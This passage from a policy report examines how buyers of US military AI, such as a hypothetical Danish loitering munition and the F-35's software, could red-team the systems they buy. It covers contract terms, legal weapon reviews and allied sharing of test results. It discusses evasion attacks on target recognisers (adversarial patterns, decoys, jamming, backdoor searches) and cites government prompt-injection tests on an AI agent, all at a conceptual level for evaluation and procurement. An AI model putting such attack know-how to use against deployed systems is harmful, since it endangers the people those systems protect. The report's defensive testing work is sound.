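Reverse engineering is harder to classify. A team that rebuilt the model from its outputs would not have altered the weapon, but might have made a replica. Buyers also promise to protect proprietary rights "by all means available", a promise that an American lawyer would probably cite against any attempt to extract the model.

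The United States may also build in anti-tamper protection, which can, for example, erase software when someone opens the casing. DSCA assures buyers that this protection will not affect operations as long as they follow the technical documentation, but that assurance would not cover a red team that takes the weapon apart. US officials can also inspect the weapons and the buyer's inventory records, so they might well notice if a weapon were missing or dismantled.

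Newer terms for group purchases, in DSCA's *Basic Retransfer Assurances and Foreign Military Sales Case Standard Terms and Conditions*, keep the ban on unapproved modification. Each country in the group also promises not to share possession of its weapons with the others, although a separate section covers transfers that Washington has approved. If five European countries bought the same drone together, they could not pass one from laboratory to laboratory without that approval.

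The Pentagon normally buys for a foreign customer under the contract clauses it would use for itself, but it can agree to different ones if the customer asks and the LOA records them. A buyer could therefore request a right to attack-test the weapon. It should ask early, because the United States gives almost no warranty and normally rejects claims about deficient items made more than a year after delivery. There is an exception for hidden defects in "unusual and compelling circumstances", but it is doubtful that a recogniser that fails only when an enemy deceives it counts as defective.

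### What the F-35's buyers were promised

The F-35 is a piloted aircraft, but its software combines sensor data and identifies threats, and foreign air forces depend on the United States to update it. In March 2006 British and Australian officials told Congress that they would not sign up for the next phase of the F-35 programme without the technology to operate and sustain their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

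President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the jet, and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it (FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty*). Britain signed that December, and its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, said the United States had given the necessary assurances, FlightGlobal reported.

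Those assurances did not include the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who handled the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not release it to any partner. "That includes everybody," he said, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. An observer of the programme quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) said the United States was probably worried that British defence firms employed citizens of other European countries, whom it could not be sure of.

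Instead of the code, partners got shared laboratories in the United States. These prepare mission data, the files that help an F-35 recognise enemy radars and plan a route around them. Partners and other foreign customers pay the full cost. The page 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, from the US Air Force unit in charge, lists the staff:

| Laboratory | Foreign staff | US staff |
|---|---|---|
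| Australia, Canada and UK | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| All other foreign users | None listed | 40 |

The laboratories connect real F-35 hardware to simulated inputs, so a British team can check whether its data file would enable the aircraft to identify a particular radar. However, US security rules reserve certain jobs for American citizens, and US policy forbids the customer nations from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain can therefore test its own data under American supervision, but this does not leave it free to attack the software that uses the data.

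Israel has more freedom. TWZ's *Israel is getting a single F-35 test jet unlike any other* reported in 2017 that Israel had won the right to add its own command-and-control software on top of the jet's basic programming, do major maintenance at home and receive a specially built test aircraft. A test aircraft lets engineers try risky changes without taking a combat jet out of service, and would be useful to a red team for the same reason. It is not publicly known whether Israel has used the aircraft for red-teaming.

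Israel did not gain full independence either. The 2009 refusal also covered Israel's request for source code, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, still does some of the work on the jets' software. JNS's *Pentagon signs $26m in contracts for Israel defense development* (2025) describes two contracts for developing and integrating software on Israel's jets. Chomsky reports in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel's F-35I Adir* that the Pentagon signed another in April 2026, worth $11.4 million and due to run until March 2030. Israel pays for this contract through a Foreign Military Sale, so such sales can include special software terms for one customer.

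### No kill switch, but plenty of dependence

Europeans began to discuss these arrangements more urgently in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in several countries asked whether Washington could disable their F-35s remotely. The Belgian chief of defence said there was no indication that it could, and the Swiss defence department said it was impossible. The Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" in a statement included in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*.

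TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a kill switch but argued that Washington could get the same result more slowly by withholding spare parts, mission data and network access. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) adds delayed software updates to the list. The United States has cut off a partner before, expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 over its purchase of Russian air defence missiles. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI told worried Europeans that they depended on the United States for so much else, including targeting and munitions, that F-35 software was not their main problem.

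In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that an owner could force it to accept unauthorised software. *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that Tuinman gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively. A country that tried it would risk legal action from Lockheed Martin and the loss of its supply of spare parts.

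A buyer that runs attack tests in secret faces the same threat. Even if its engineers could get past the anti-tamper protection and copy a model, a small country might find one weakness and lose the support that keeps its whole fleet working. Consent therefore matters to most buyers as much for practical reasons as for legal ones.

### A duty to review weapons

By contrast, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This applies to acquiring a weapon as well as developing one, according to the text in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016) confirms that this includes weapons bought off the shelf. The buyer has to do its own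 review, and the ICRC's 2006 guide advises it to get the relevant data from the vendor before the purchase.

In 2016 the ICRC knew of only 15 to 20 countries that conducted legal reviews of weapons, though the protocol had 174 parties. Its examples included Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States, which is not a party. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of national policy, a practice older than the protocol, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

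Article 36 requires the buyer to review a weapon but gives it no rights against the seller, so neither the US government nor an American manufacturer has to open a model for a Danish lawyer to review. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that engineers in industry choose the training data, software design and tests that largely determine whether an AI product can comply with the law. The buyer's best chance to influence those choices, or at least learn about them, is the purchase contract.

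A state that cannot inspect a model can still review it, mostly by watching what the weapon does. Even with access to the model, reviewers would still have to test it because, as with the missile detector, nobody could find the flaws just by examining it. But access would let them run many more tests and search directly for the model's worst failures.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon also care about only some of the failures that interest a red team. If a pattern on a tank's roof makes the weapon ignore the tank, the army has a military problem but usually not a legal one. If an enemy can make the weapon attack an ambulance, or the weapon does so by itself in fog, the lawyers have to ask whether soldiers can reliably direct it at military targets. Lawyers could disagree about how far a review must anticipate enemy deception, but it seems hard to justify leaving out a trick that the enemy is known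 to use.

Article 36 covers a weapon's use in "some or all circumstances", so reviewers who are unsure can approve it for limited use, for example in open country with no civilian traffic, instead of rejecting it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* expects states to adapt their usual methods to the characteristics of AI. The ICRC is updating its guide, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, which argues that states could make reviews cheaper and better by sharing information.

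### Denmark buys a loitering munition

A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. Suppose Denmark buys 300 of them from an American company through a Foreign Military Sale. The operator approves a search area, and the munition's recogniser then picks out tanks and artillery by itself, using a daylight camera and a thermal camera. The company also sells a training version with the same cameras and software but a parachute instead of a warhead.

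| Test | What Denmark needs | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Heated inflatable tanks next to real ones | Training version and a range | How often the munition chooses the decoy |
| Radio jamming and false satellite signals | The same, plus permission to transmit | Whether it gives up, carries on or searches the wrong area |
| Snow, hedges, tractors, buses and ambulances | The same, in several seasons | How often it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets |
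| Patterns computed on a free model | Training version and printed sheets | Whether the attack transfers; if it doesn't, another pattern still might |
| Patterns computed on the munition's own model | The model, or many answers from it with scores | Something much closer to the worst case |
| Search for a planted backdoor | The model and its training data | Whether anyone taught it to ignore or attack particular objects |

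Denmark could usefully do the first four tests with only the weapon. They would cover the decoys, jamming and makeshift camouflage that have caused trouble in Ukraine. They would also show how well the recogniser works in Danish winters and around Danish farm machinery, which an American test team may never have tried.

The weakness of flight tests is that too few can be flown. By the formula used for the vehicle trials, 60 passes by civilian buses without a mistake would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 5 per cent. A reviewer who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 would need 2,995 such passes. At ten passes a day, that would take about ten months and cover only one kind of vehicle, in the weather Denmark had during that period.

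A copy of the model running on a computer could process 2,995 pictures in minutes. Without a copy, Denmark might still be able to do some of this testing by putting the munition on a bench and showing its camera pictures on a screen. This would not alter the weapon, but the software might not search for targets while the munition is on the ground. The thermal camera would also need a different set-up, because a screen does not give off heat like a tank.

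Denmark would also see very little of what the recogniser was doing. If the munition reports only its final choice, the testers can't tell whether it rejected an ambulance easily or nearly chose it as a target. With a score for each object, they could change a pattern slightly, see whether the score rose or fell, and work towards a successful attack. Without scores the search is much slower, so if a month of testing finds little, the reason may be the method rather than the munition's robustness.

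### After a software update

A year later the company sends new software that recognises more types of vehicle. Denmark's results are for the old version. Under the ICRC's guide, a modified weapon may need a new review, but reviews take time, and changing a map colour needs less scrutiny than retraining the recogniser. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that experience with cyber weapons, which also change after approval, can help states decide what should trigger a new review.

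The Pentagon's own operational test office, DOT&E, required a separate addendum to the F-35 test plan for one software version, 41R01, and approved it in October 2025. Denmark could reasonably cite this to argue that its testers also need a plan for a new version.

A practical answer is for Denmark to rerun a fixed set of scenes after each update and compare the results scene by scene. If the old and new versions each fail on four of 200 scenes, the totals match, but the four scenes may be different. For example, the company may have trained the recogniser to ignore tractors, and it now also ignores a self-propelled gun parked in a barn. Denmark should also add new scenes each time and withhold some of them from the company, which might otherwise train the model to pass the scenes it knows about.

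Denmark can't always wait for the results. If the update fixes a weakness that an enemy has begun to exploit, soldiers keep the faulty version until testing ends. Denmark could load the update on some of the munitions at once and restrict where operators may use them while it retests. This works only if the contract lets Denmark keep the old software on the rest.

### Why sellers refuse and buyers insist

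An American official would worry first about leaks, as with the red-team report. Shephard Media's *Access denied* points out that a copy of the F-35's software would reveal many of the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses to Russia or China. Any working attack that a Danish red team developed against an American weapon would also be a new secret, and Denmark would have to protect it for as long as US forces used the weapon.

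Besides the risk of helping a rival, the manufacturer worries that it may be blamed if an altered copy fails in ways the company never tested. It may also fear that each buyer will find a different weakness and demand a free repair.

These are good reasons to protect the model file, but weaker reasons to forbid tests from the outside. An enemy can put up decoys and jam signals without permission. If Denmark is not allowed to test the weapon against the same tricks first, its soldiers will find out in battle how it responds.

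The buyer's case is stronger still because testing can reveal what it can't find out in other ways. US disclosure rules may keep known weaknesses from a buyer until the sale is complete. Denmark must review the munition before adopting it, faces conditions the American testers may not have studied, and can't be certain how long American support will last. On the need for review, Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, said in a December 2025 parliamentary answer, *F-35 Aircraft* (Pollard, 2025), that Britain's "in-depth understanding" of the jet allowed it to assess risks against the Geneva Convention before committing it to operations. He did not say whether Britain got that understanding from its own tests.

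Some buyers have more bargaining power than others. Israel had a long record of modifying American jets without compromising their technology. France has been more relaxed about India fitting Israeli equipment to Indian Rafale fighters, which Shephard Media considers one reason for the aircraft's success there. A customer that can credibly buy elsewhere has a better chance of getting test rights than one that has already trained its pilots on the seller's aircraft.

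### Ways to test without handing over the model

Danish testers could attack-test the munition in the United States, with American staff present. The United States already has a legal framework for shared testing, and 33 arrangements with partner countries were in effect in fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E. One lets Australian engineers test their procedures for bomb disposal and for defence against chemical and biological weapons at a range in Utah until 2031.

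The F-35 is a closer model. The US Department of Defense and UK Ministry of Defence agreed in their *JSF IOT&E MOU* to test the aircraft together in realistic conditions. The joint team was to work in the United States under an American director and write reports that each country could use to decide whether to field the jet. An executive committee of three Americans, one of them non-voting, and one Briton would oversee it. AFOTEC's *F-35 Operational Test Expands to Include United Kingdom and Australia* describes Britain and Australia joining the American operational tests.

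In return, Britain accepted that each country's disclosure policy overrides the promise to share results, and that it needs written American consent to use the joint findings for anything other than the F-35. If Denmark signed a similar agreement and found a pattern that fooled the munition, it might have to ask Washington before trying the same pattern on a German drone. Denmark would therefore want the right to reuse a method, even if the exact pattern stayed restricted.

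Witnessed tests, like field trials, need an opponent who is free to choose the attacks. The Danes should be able to bring their own decoys, choose some conditions on the day and repeat a run that looks suspicious. The Americans would learn which tricks Denmark knows, and perhaps which vehicles it worries about, so both sides would reveal information.

Escrow means leaving the model, its training records and the update tools with a neutral custodian, who releases them after an agreed event, such as the company going bankrupt or ending support. Software customers often use it to guard against losing a supplier. It would not help a Danish review before purchase much unless the custodian could also run tests. The US government would have to approve a foreign custodian. It might not accept a release condition that took effect when it cut off support itself, which is the case that worries Europeans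 most.

A sealed test computer may be the best compromise for frequent tests. It would run the munition's current recogniser at a Danish laboratory and return a label and a score for each picture, but keep the model encrypted. Denmark could check its 2,995 buses in an afternoon and repeat the test after each update. Denmark would still have to fly the real munition to test whether its camera can be dazzled or its satellite receiver spoofed, because the computer has neither.

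The two sides would probably argue about how many pictures Denmark could submit. Thousands of answers would let the Danes search properly for weaknesses, but would also let them train a fairly good copy of the model. The company could record every query, limit the daily number or return rounded scores. Each measure would make copying harder but would also make some attacks harder to find, so the contract should base the limit on the tests Denmark needs to run.

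Denmark has the most influence before it signs. In its letter of request, it could ask for the LOA to include the training version, the sealed computer, a set number of witnessed trials and a period to retest each update. It could also ask for the right to tell named allies that use the same munition what kind of attack had worked. If Denmark raises these points only after delivery, the standard terms entitle it only to consultations with Washington.

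## Will one ally accept another's test results?

The last of the seven steps of cooperation is for a country that can't attack-test a weapon itself to rely on an ally that has done so. Allies already accept some of each other's work on ordinary equipment, but no public agreement commits them to accept the results of attack tests on military AI.

| Arrangement | What one country accepts from another | What it still decides for itself |
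|---|---|---|
| NATO quality assurance | Inspection of a supplier's work | What the contract should require |
| Military airworthiness recognition | Approvals by another aviation authority | Whether its own aircraft may fly |
| International test procedures | A way of running a test, and data from it | Whether the equipment is good enough |
| Common Criteria | A certificate for a security product | Whether the product suits its networks |
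| US cooperative test agreements | Access to ranges, and sometimes joint reports | What the results mean for its own forces |

### Inspectors at the factory

Suppose Norway orders drones from a Spanish factory. Under *STANAG 4107* (2025), a NATO standardisation agreement, Norway can ask Spanish government inspectors to check the work. It sends them the contract and explains which risks worry it. The inspectors must tell Norway at once about any major deficiency that stops their work, and can sign a statement that they have done the checks. Norway should ask only if it could not check the quality properly after delivery.

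The terms make it easy for Spain to agree. The service is normally free, but Spain can negotiate a charge if the work is unusually expensive. If the drones are defective, the manufacturer remains responsible and Spain is not liable, although its inspectors must help investigate. Each country also needs a competent inspection authority, and the March 2025 contact list includes one for 28 of NATO's 32 members.

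Partner countries may adopt the standard, as Ukraine did in October 2025, but NATO provides the mutual service only to its members and agencies, so Australia and New Zealand would need separate agreements. The United States has ratified the agreement with reservations, according to DFARS's *246.406 Foreign governments* (2026), part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules.

The inspectors check whether the supplier meets the contract's quality requirements, which could include that the drone's recogniser finds 90 per cent of vehicles in clear pictures. They have no reason to test whether a printed pattern on a lorry fools the recogniser unless Norway has written such a test into the contract. Buyers using NATO's guide do consider whether software could put safety, security or operations at risk, and whether the product will change during its life. Both are true of an AI-enabled drone, but under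 the guide the buyer then adds quality clauses to the contract rather than arranging a red team.

### Trusting another country's aviation authority

Military airworthiness authorities decide whether aircraft are safe to fly. In Europe they have worked on common rules since 2008 through a forum at the European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU's defence cooperation agency. One authority can formally recognise another after examining its answers to a standard questionnaire about its legal powers, staff and procedures and, if necessary, visiting it. Recognition covers a defined scope, such as approvals of maintenance companies.

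This saves work because the first country assesses the other authority once, instead of repeating every approval. Allies could do the same for AI by assessing the skills, independence, equipment and record-keeping of each other's red teams. That would be quicker than reviewing every report, but they would have to agree on what a competent AI red team can do. The US Defense Department was still trying to define this for its own teams in 2025.

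Aviation rules also cover changes made after approval. The designer classifies each change as minor or major, and major changes need closer review. For AI, allies would have to agree on when retraining counts as a major change. But airworthiness covers only safe flight, so an airworthy drone can still mistake a bus for a tank.

### Four countries, one test procedure

The United States, Britain, France and West Germany signed a memorandum in 1983 on accepting each other's tests when they buy defence equipment. According to the US Department of Defense's *International Cooperation in Acquisition, Technology and Logistics (IC in AT&L) Handbook* (2012), they chose to do this through common instructions called International Test Operations Procedures. One country leads the drafting of each procedure, experts from all four work on it, and all four members of a steering committee must sign it. Each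 country must then consider the procedure for its future tests but does not have to use it.

Document Center's *FSC Standardization Area ISDA*, a commercial catalogue, lists test procedures for driving tracked vehicles through water and for measuring pressure in a gun barrel. Results from such tests transfer well because no adversary is changing the conditions to make the equipment fail, and a second tank of the same model should behave much like the first. The catalogue also lists procedures for testing software performance and safety-critical software, but no shared procedure for attacking an AI model appears to be public.

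In 2012 the four countries let others join a working group for up to two years, without voting rights, and use the procedures they helped to develop. NATO has adopted some procedures or based its own standards on them, so work by four countries can reach all 32 NATO members. An AI group could start in the same way, with a few countries that have red teams. The US Department of Defense lists reusable data and fewer duplicate tests among the benefits of the four-country arrangement, but doesn't say how often any of the four has bought equipment without repeating a partner's tests.

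The record of Foreign Comparative Testing, the American programme that tries out allied equipment, suggests that buyers have good reason to repeat an ally's tests. By about 2012 the programme had completed 581 projects, and only 298 of the products, about half, had met the American sponsor's requirements. Many of the others probably suited the forces they were built for, since American requirements may differ. But if the United States had accepted every product on its home country's assurance, it would often have bought something that did not meet its needs. The programme continues. According to a briefing by the US Department of Defense (2025), US forces need no international agreement to buy just enough of a foreign product to test it.

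### Certificates and fake faces

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and encryption software. A licensed laboratory tests a product, a national authority issues a certificate, and other participating governments recognise it, within agreed limits. A buyer in Canada can therefore rely on an evaluation done in Germany. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, including Ukraine, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Many recognise certificates but do not issue them.

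Mutual recognition under Common Criteria works because laboratories evaluate similar products against the same published requirements. For some biometric products, which recognise people, those requirements include testing with attacks. In 2020 and 2021, Common Criteria announced draft "presentation attack toolboxes" for face, eye, vein and fingerprint recognition. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask or an artificial finger. This is an evasion attack, and many face recognisers are AI models. The toolboxes may be the nearest thing to an internationally recognised attack test on AI, though they are more likely to be used on systems that unlock phones than on systems that guide drones.

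Certificates stay on the main list for five years and then move to an archive. That may be reasonable for a smart card, but a military recogniser retrained every month would go through 60 versions in that time.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that testing individual products mattered less than it once did and that good security also depends on design, awareness of threats and a fast response. Britain still recognises other countries' certificates. New Zealand has also stopped issuing its own. Small allies benefit when they can use tests without running them, but this depends on enough other countries continuing to test. An AI scheme would face the same problem, and experts would be scarcer.

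### Sharing the range

Section 2350l of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary, with the secretary of state's approval, make agreements for the United States and another country to test equipment at each other's facilities. It does not require either country to accept the other's results. The visiting country pays the direct costs, and pays indirect costs only if the agreement provides for them.

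The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees bilateral agreements and two multilateral ones, one among the Five Eyes and one with France, Germany, Italy and Britain. Some projects come close to adversarial testing of AI. DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)* describes an arrangement, running until April 2027, to test British cameras and imaging systems against lasers at a US Army laboratory in Maryland. These tests target sensors that an AI system would depend on, but not the AI itself. A Five Eyes working group on cyber security assessment, set up in December 2022, aims to make joint weapon systems more secure.

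Two other groups deal with autonomy. One, with Italy, exchanges test procedures for uncrewed vehicles, including armed ones. As part of the other, with Germany, the US Army lent measuring equipment and software to a Bundeswehr robotics centre in Koblenz so that Germany could standardise its tests of autonomous vehicles. If both armies measure speed, position and failures in the same way, each can at least understand the other's figures. DOT&E does not mention attacks on the vehicles' AI in either case.

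The joint F-35 tests by Australia, Britain and the United States show how allies can move towards accepting one another's test results. The current arrangement runs from October 2023 to October 2033, and one of its aims is to avoid paying for the same test twice. Each country finds the results easier to trust because its own people helped to produce them.

Cost is also the reason for HyFliTE, an AUKUS project to test hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Australia, Britain and the United States announced it in November 2024, with up to six flight campaigns by 2028 and a shared budget of $252 million. They agreed to use each other's test facilities and share technical information. Six campaigns would average $42 million each, so none of the three countries would want to repeat a flight just to confirm a partner's reading. They do not appear to have published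 results.

A red team with a copy of a recogniser can repeat a digital attack at almost no cost, so a cautious ally has less reason to accept another ally's result. Field trials with real vehicles are harder to repeat, like the hypersonic flight tests under HyFliTE. In 2020, DOT&E named hypersonic vehicles and autonomous systems among the technologies that the United States might test abroad.

### A standard for AI that has yet to appear

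NATO expected its Data and AI Review Board, made up of experts from member countries, to have a certification standard ready by the end of 2023. The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles of responsible use into checks that developers and military users could carry out, and to bring something closer to mutual recognition. As of December 2026, no finished version appears to be public. NATO may be using one internally, but companies and partner countries cannot prepare for it until they see it.

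Even a finished standard might not settle whether Denmark should accept the results of a British adversarial test. A certificate could show that a developer had documented its training data, named someone responsible and tested the system for its intended use. That is useful, but a well-documented recogniser can still fail to recognise a lorry covered in an adversarial pattern.

The EDA's May 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence brings together definitions, existing standards and advice on developing, verifying and certifying such systems. It gives European ministries a common vocabulary and may help them write contracts, but it does not create a test mark that one country must accept from another. The agency appears to have no such scheme in operation as of late 2026. The EU's AI Act won't create one either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The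 agency's airworthiness work suggests how mutual recognition could develop, though aviation authorities had decades of experience with aircraft before they began to recognise each other.

The United States launched the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 with 12 other countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Officials use it to compare policies and experience in military AI, including testing. It could be a good place to negotiate common test records, because it includes allies on both sides of the Pacific. The partnership does not appear to have published a shared attack test or an agreement to accept results, and little about its recent work is public.

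### Why results on AI travel badly

Suppose Britain tests a drone's object-recognition model over dry grass in July and finds it robust. Norway flies the same drone over snow, with a newer version of the model and a different thermal camera. Norway also expects Russian decoys and jamming, whereas the British test used adversarial patterns from published research. Each difference gives Norway a reason to doubt that the British result applies.

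Norway has to test a recogniser in snow, or have good evidence from closely related models, because nobody can reliably calculate how snow will affect its performance. Engineers can often calculate how cold will affect an engine.

Opponents make an ally's test results even harder to rely on because they can adapt. An enemy who learns that a recogniser resists ten known patterns will look for an eleventh, whereas a gun barrel that withstands a certain pressure in Britain will withstand it in Norway, no matter who has read about the test.

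Tests by civilian AI institutes show how much a result can depend on the attacks used. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published prompt-injection tests of an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. The institute then developed new attacks with its British counterpart, and the best of these succeeded in 81 per cent of cases against the same model. An ally that had accepted the first result would have thought the agent fairly robust.

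### Counting trials together

If allies do share results, they can learn more from the same number of tests. Suppose Britain runs 300 independent trials of a recogniser against a certain kind of attack and sees no failures. By the formula used earlier for vehicle trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If Norway runs 300 more, also without a failure, the bound for all 600 is about 0.5 per cent, or roughly three divided by the number of trials. Each country would otherwise have had to run twice as many trials to reach that bound.

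The calculation treats all 600 trials as samples of the same thing. If Norway tested a newer version of the model, each version has only 300 trials and a bound of 1 per cent. Similarly, if 500 of the trials took place over grass and 100 over snow, the bound for snow alone is about 3 per cent. The pooled figure of 0.5 per cent applies only to that mix of grass and snow, which may not match the conditions either army will face.

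Independence is also easy to lose. Imagine that the 300 British trials are really 30 flights with ten pictures from each. If the ten pictures are nearly identical, the test contains only about 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number per flight, and r measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the outcomes within a flight are. If r is 0.5, the 300 pictures count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5 per cent. An ally can't make this correction if the report gives only the total number of pictures.

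Secrecy can also bias the pooled results, because a country is more likely to classify a failure than a success. Suppose Norway's 300 trials included six failures and Norway kept the results secret. An ally who saw only the British trials would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 per cent, but with all 600 trials it would be about 2 per cent. Governments could reduce this bias by agreeing beforehand to exchange the number of trials and failures, even if they withhold the attacks that caused the failures.

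Pooling test results, however many there are, does not account for an enemy who searches for the worst case. In an invented example, a red team can choose from 1,000 printed patterns, five of which always fool the recogniser. If the team picks a pattern at random for each of 300 trials, it has about a 22 per cent chance of never fooling the recogniser. It would then report an average failure rate below 1 per cent, which is correct because the true average is 0.5 per cent. But an enemy with a copy of the model could try all 1,000 patterns and print only the five that work, and the recogniser would then fail every time.

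A test report needs to distinguish random trials from a deliberate search for failures. For random trials, it should include how the testers chose the conditions and how many failures they saw. A month of searching without a successful attack doesn't give a failure rate, so a report on a search should describe the team's access, time and methods.

### When civilian institutes test the same model

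Several allied governments have civilian institutes that test advanced AI, and the institutes have tried to find out whether they get the same results. In the first exercise of their international network, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They tested it on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. Because they all tested the same model, any difference in their results had to come from the testing or from chance. The exercise showed that small choices, such as how testers word a prompt or set up the model, can change the scores.

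A second exercise, which the network published in 2025, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa and elsewhere translated a common set of prompts and checked whether the models' safeguards held. People and another AI model both judged the answers, and their judgements sometimes differed. Two defence red teams could likewise run identical attacks and report different success rates because they disagree about what counts as a success.

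The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of hacking skills. An agent may take dozens of steps and finish the task differently each time, so testers had to examine what it did along the way as well as the outcome. In the hacking tests, they also studied how settings such as the number of attempts affected the results.

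The American and British institutes have gone further by examining unreleased models for companies. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, each institute tested it on a different set of hacking problems. In the American tests, o1 did better than the earlier models it was compared with. In the British tests on apprentice-level tasks, it did worse than the best earlier model. Both results could be correct, because the problems were different, but a government that had accepted only one report would have been misled about how o1 compared with its predecessors.

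In these exercises, the institutes could use the same model, discuss the prompts openly and publish much of what they learned, which military testers would often be unable to do. Most of the tests measured ability or ordinary safeguards, with no sensor, terrain or enemy involved. If institutes can disagree under those conditions, defence laboratories should expect their own results to differ more.

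### Accepting part of a result

Norway could accept the British results for the same model version, camera and kinds of attack, then spend its own money on tests in snow, tests against Russian decoys and a fresh search for weaknesses. Aviation authorities similarly recognise each other's approvals within a defined scope.

An ally could check British test results by repeating a random sample of the trials. If one in ten of the recorded results were wrong in a way that a repeat would reveal, 30 repeats would find at least one error about 96 per cent of the time. This check needs few trials, but it would not show whether the British team had missed a better attack.

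The two governments would need to write the limits into the agreement. It could identify the model file by its cryptographic hash, list the sensors and attacks the test covered, and require Britain to tell Norway if a later test contradicts the result. Acceptance could lapse when the owner retrains the model, unless both countries agree that a shorter retest is enough. Norway would still be responsible for sending the drone into battle, so it would need the right to withdraw its acceptance without Britain's agreement.
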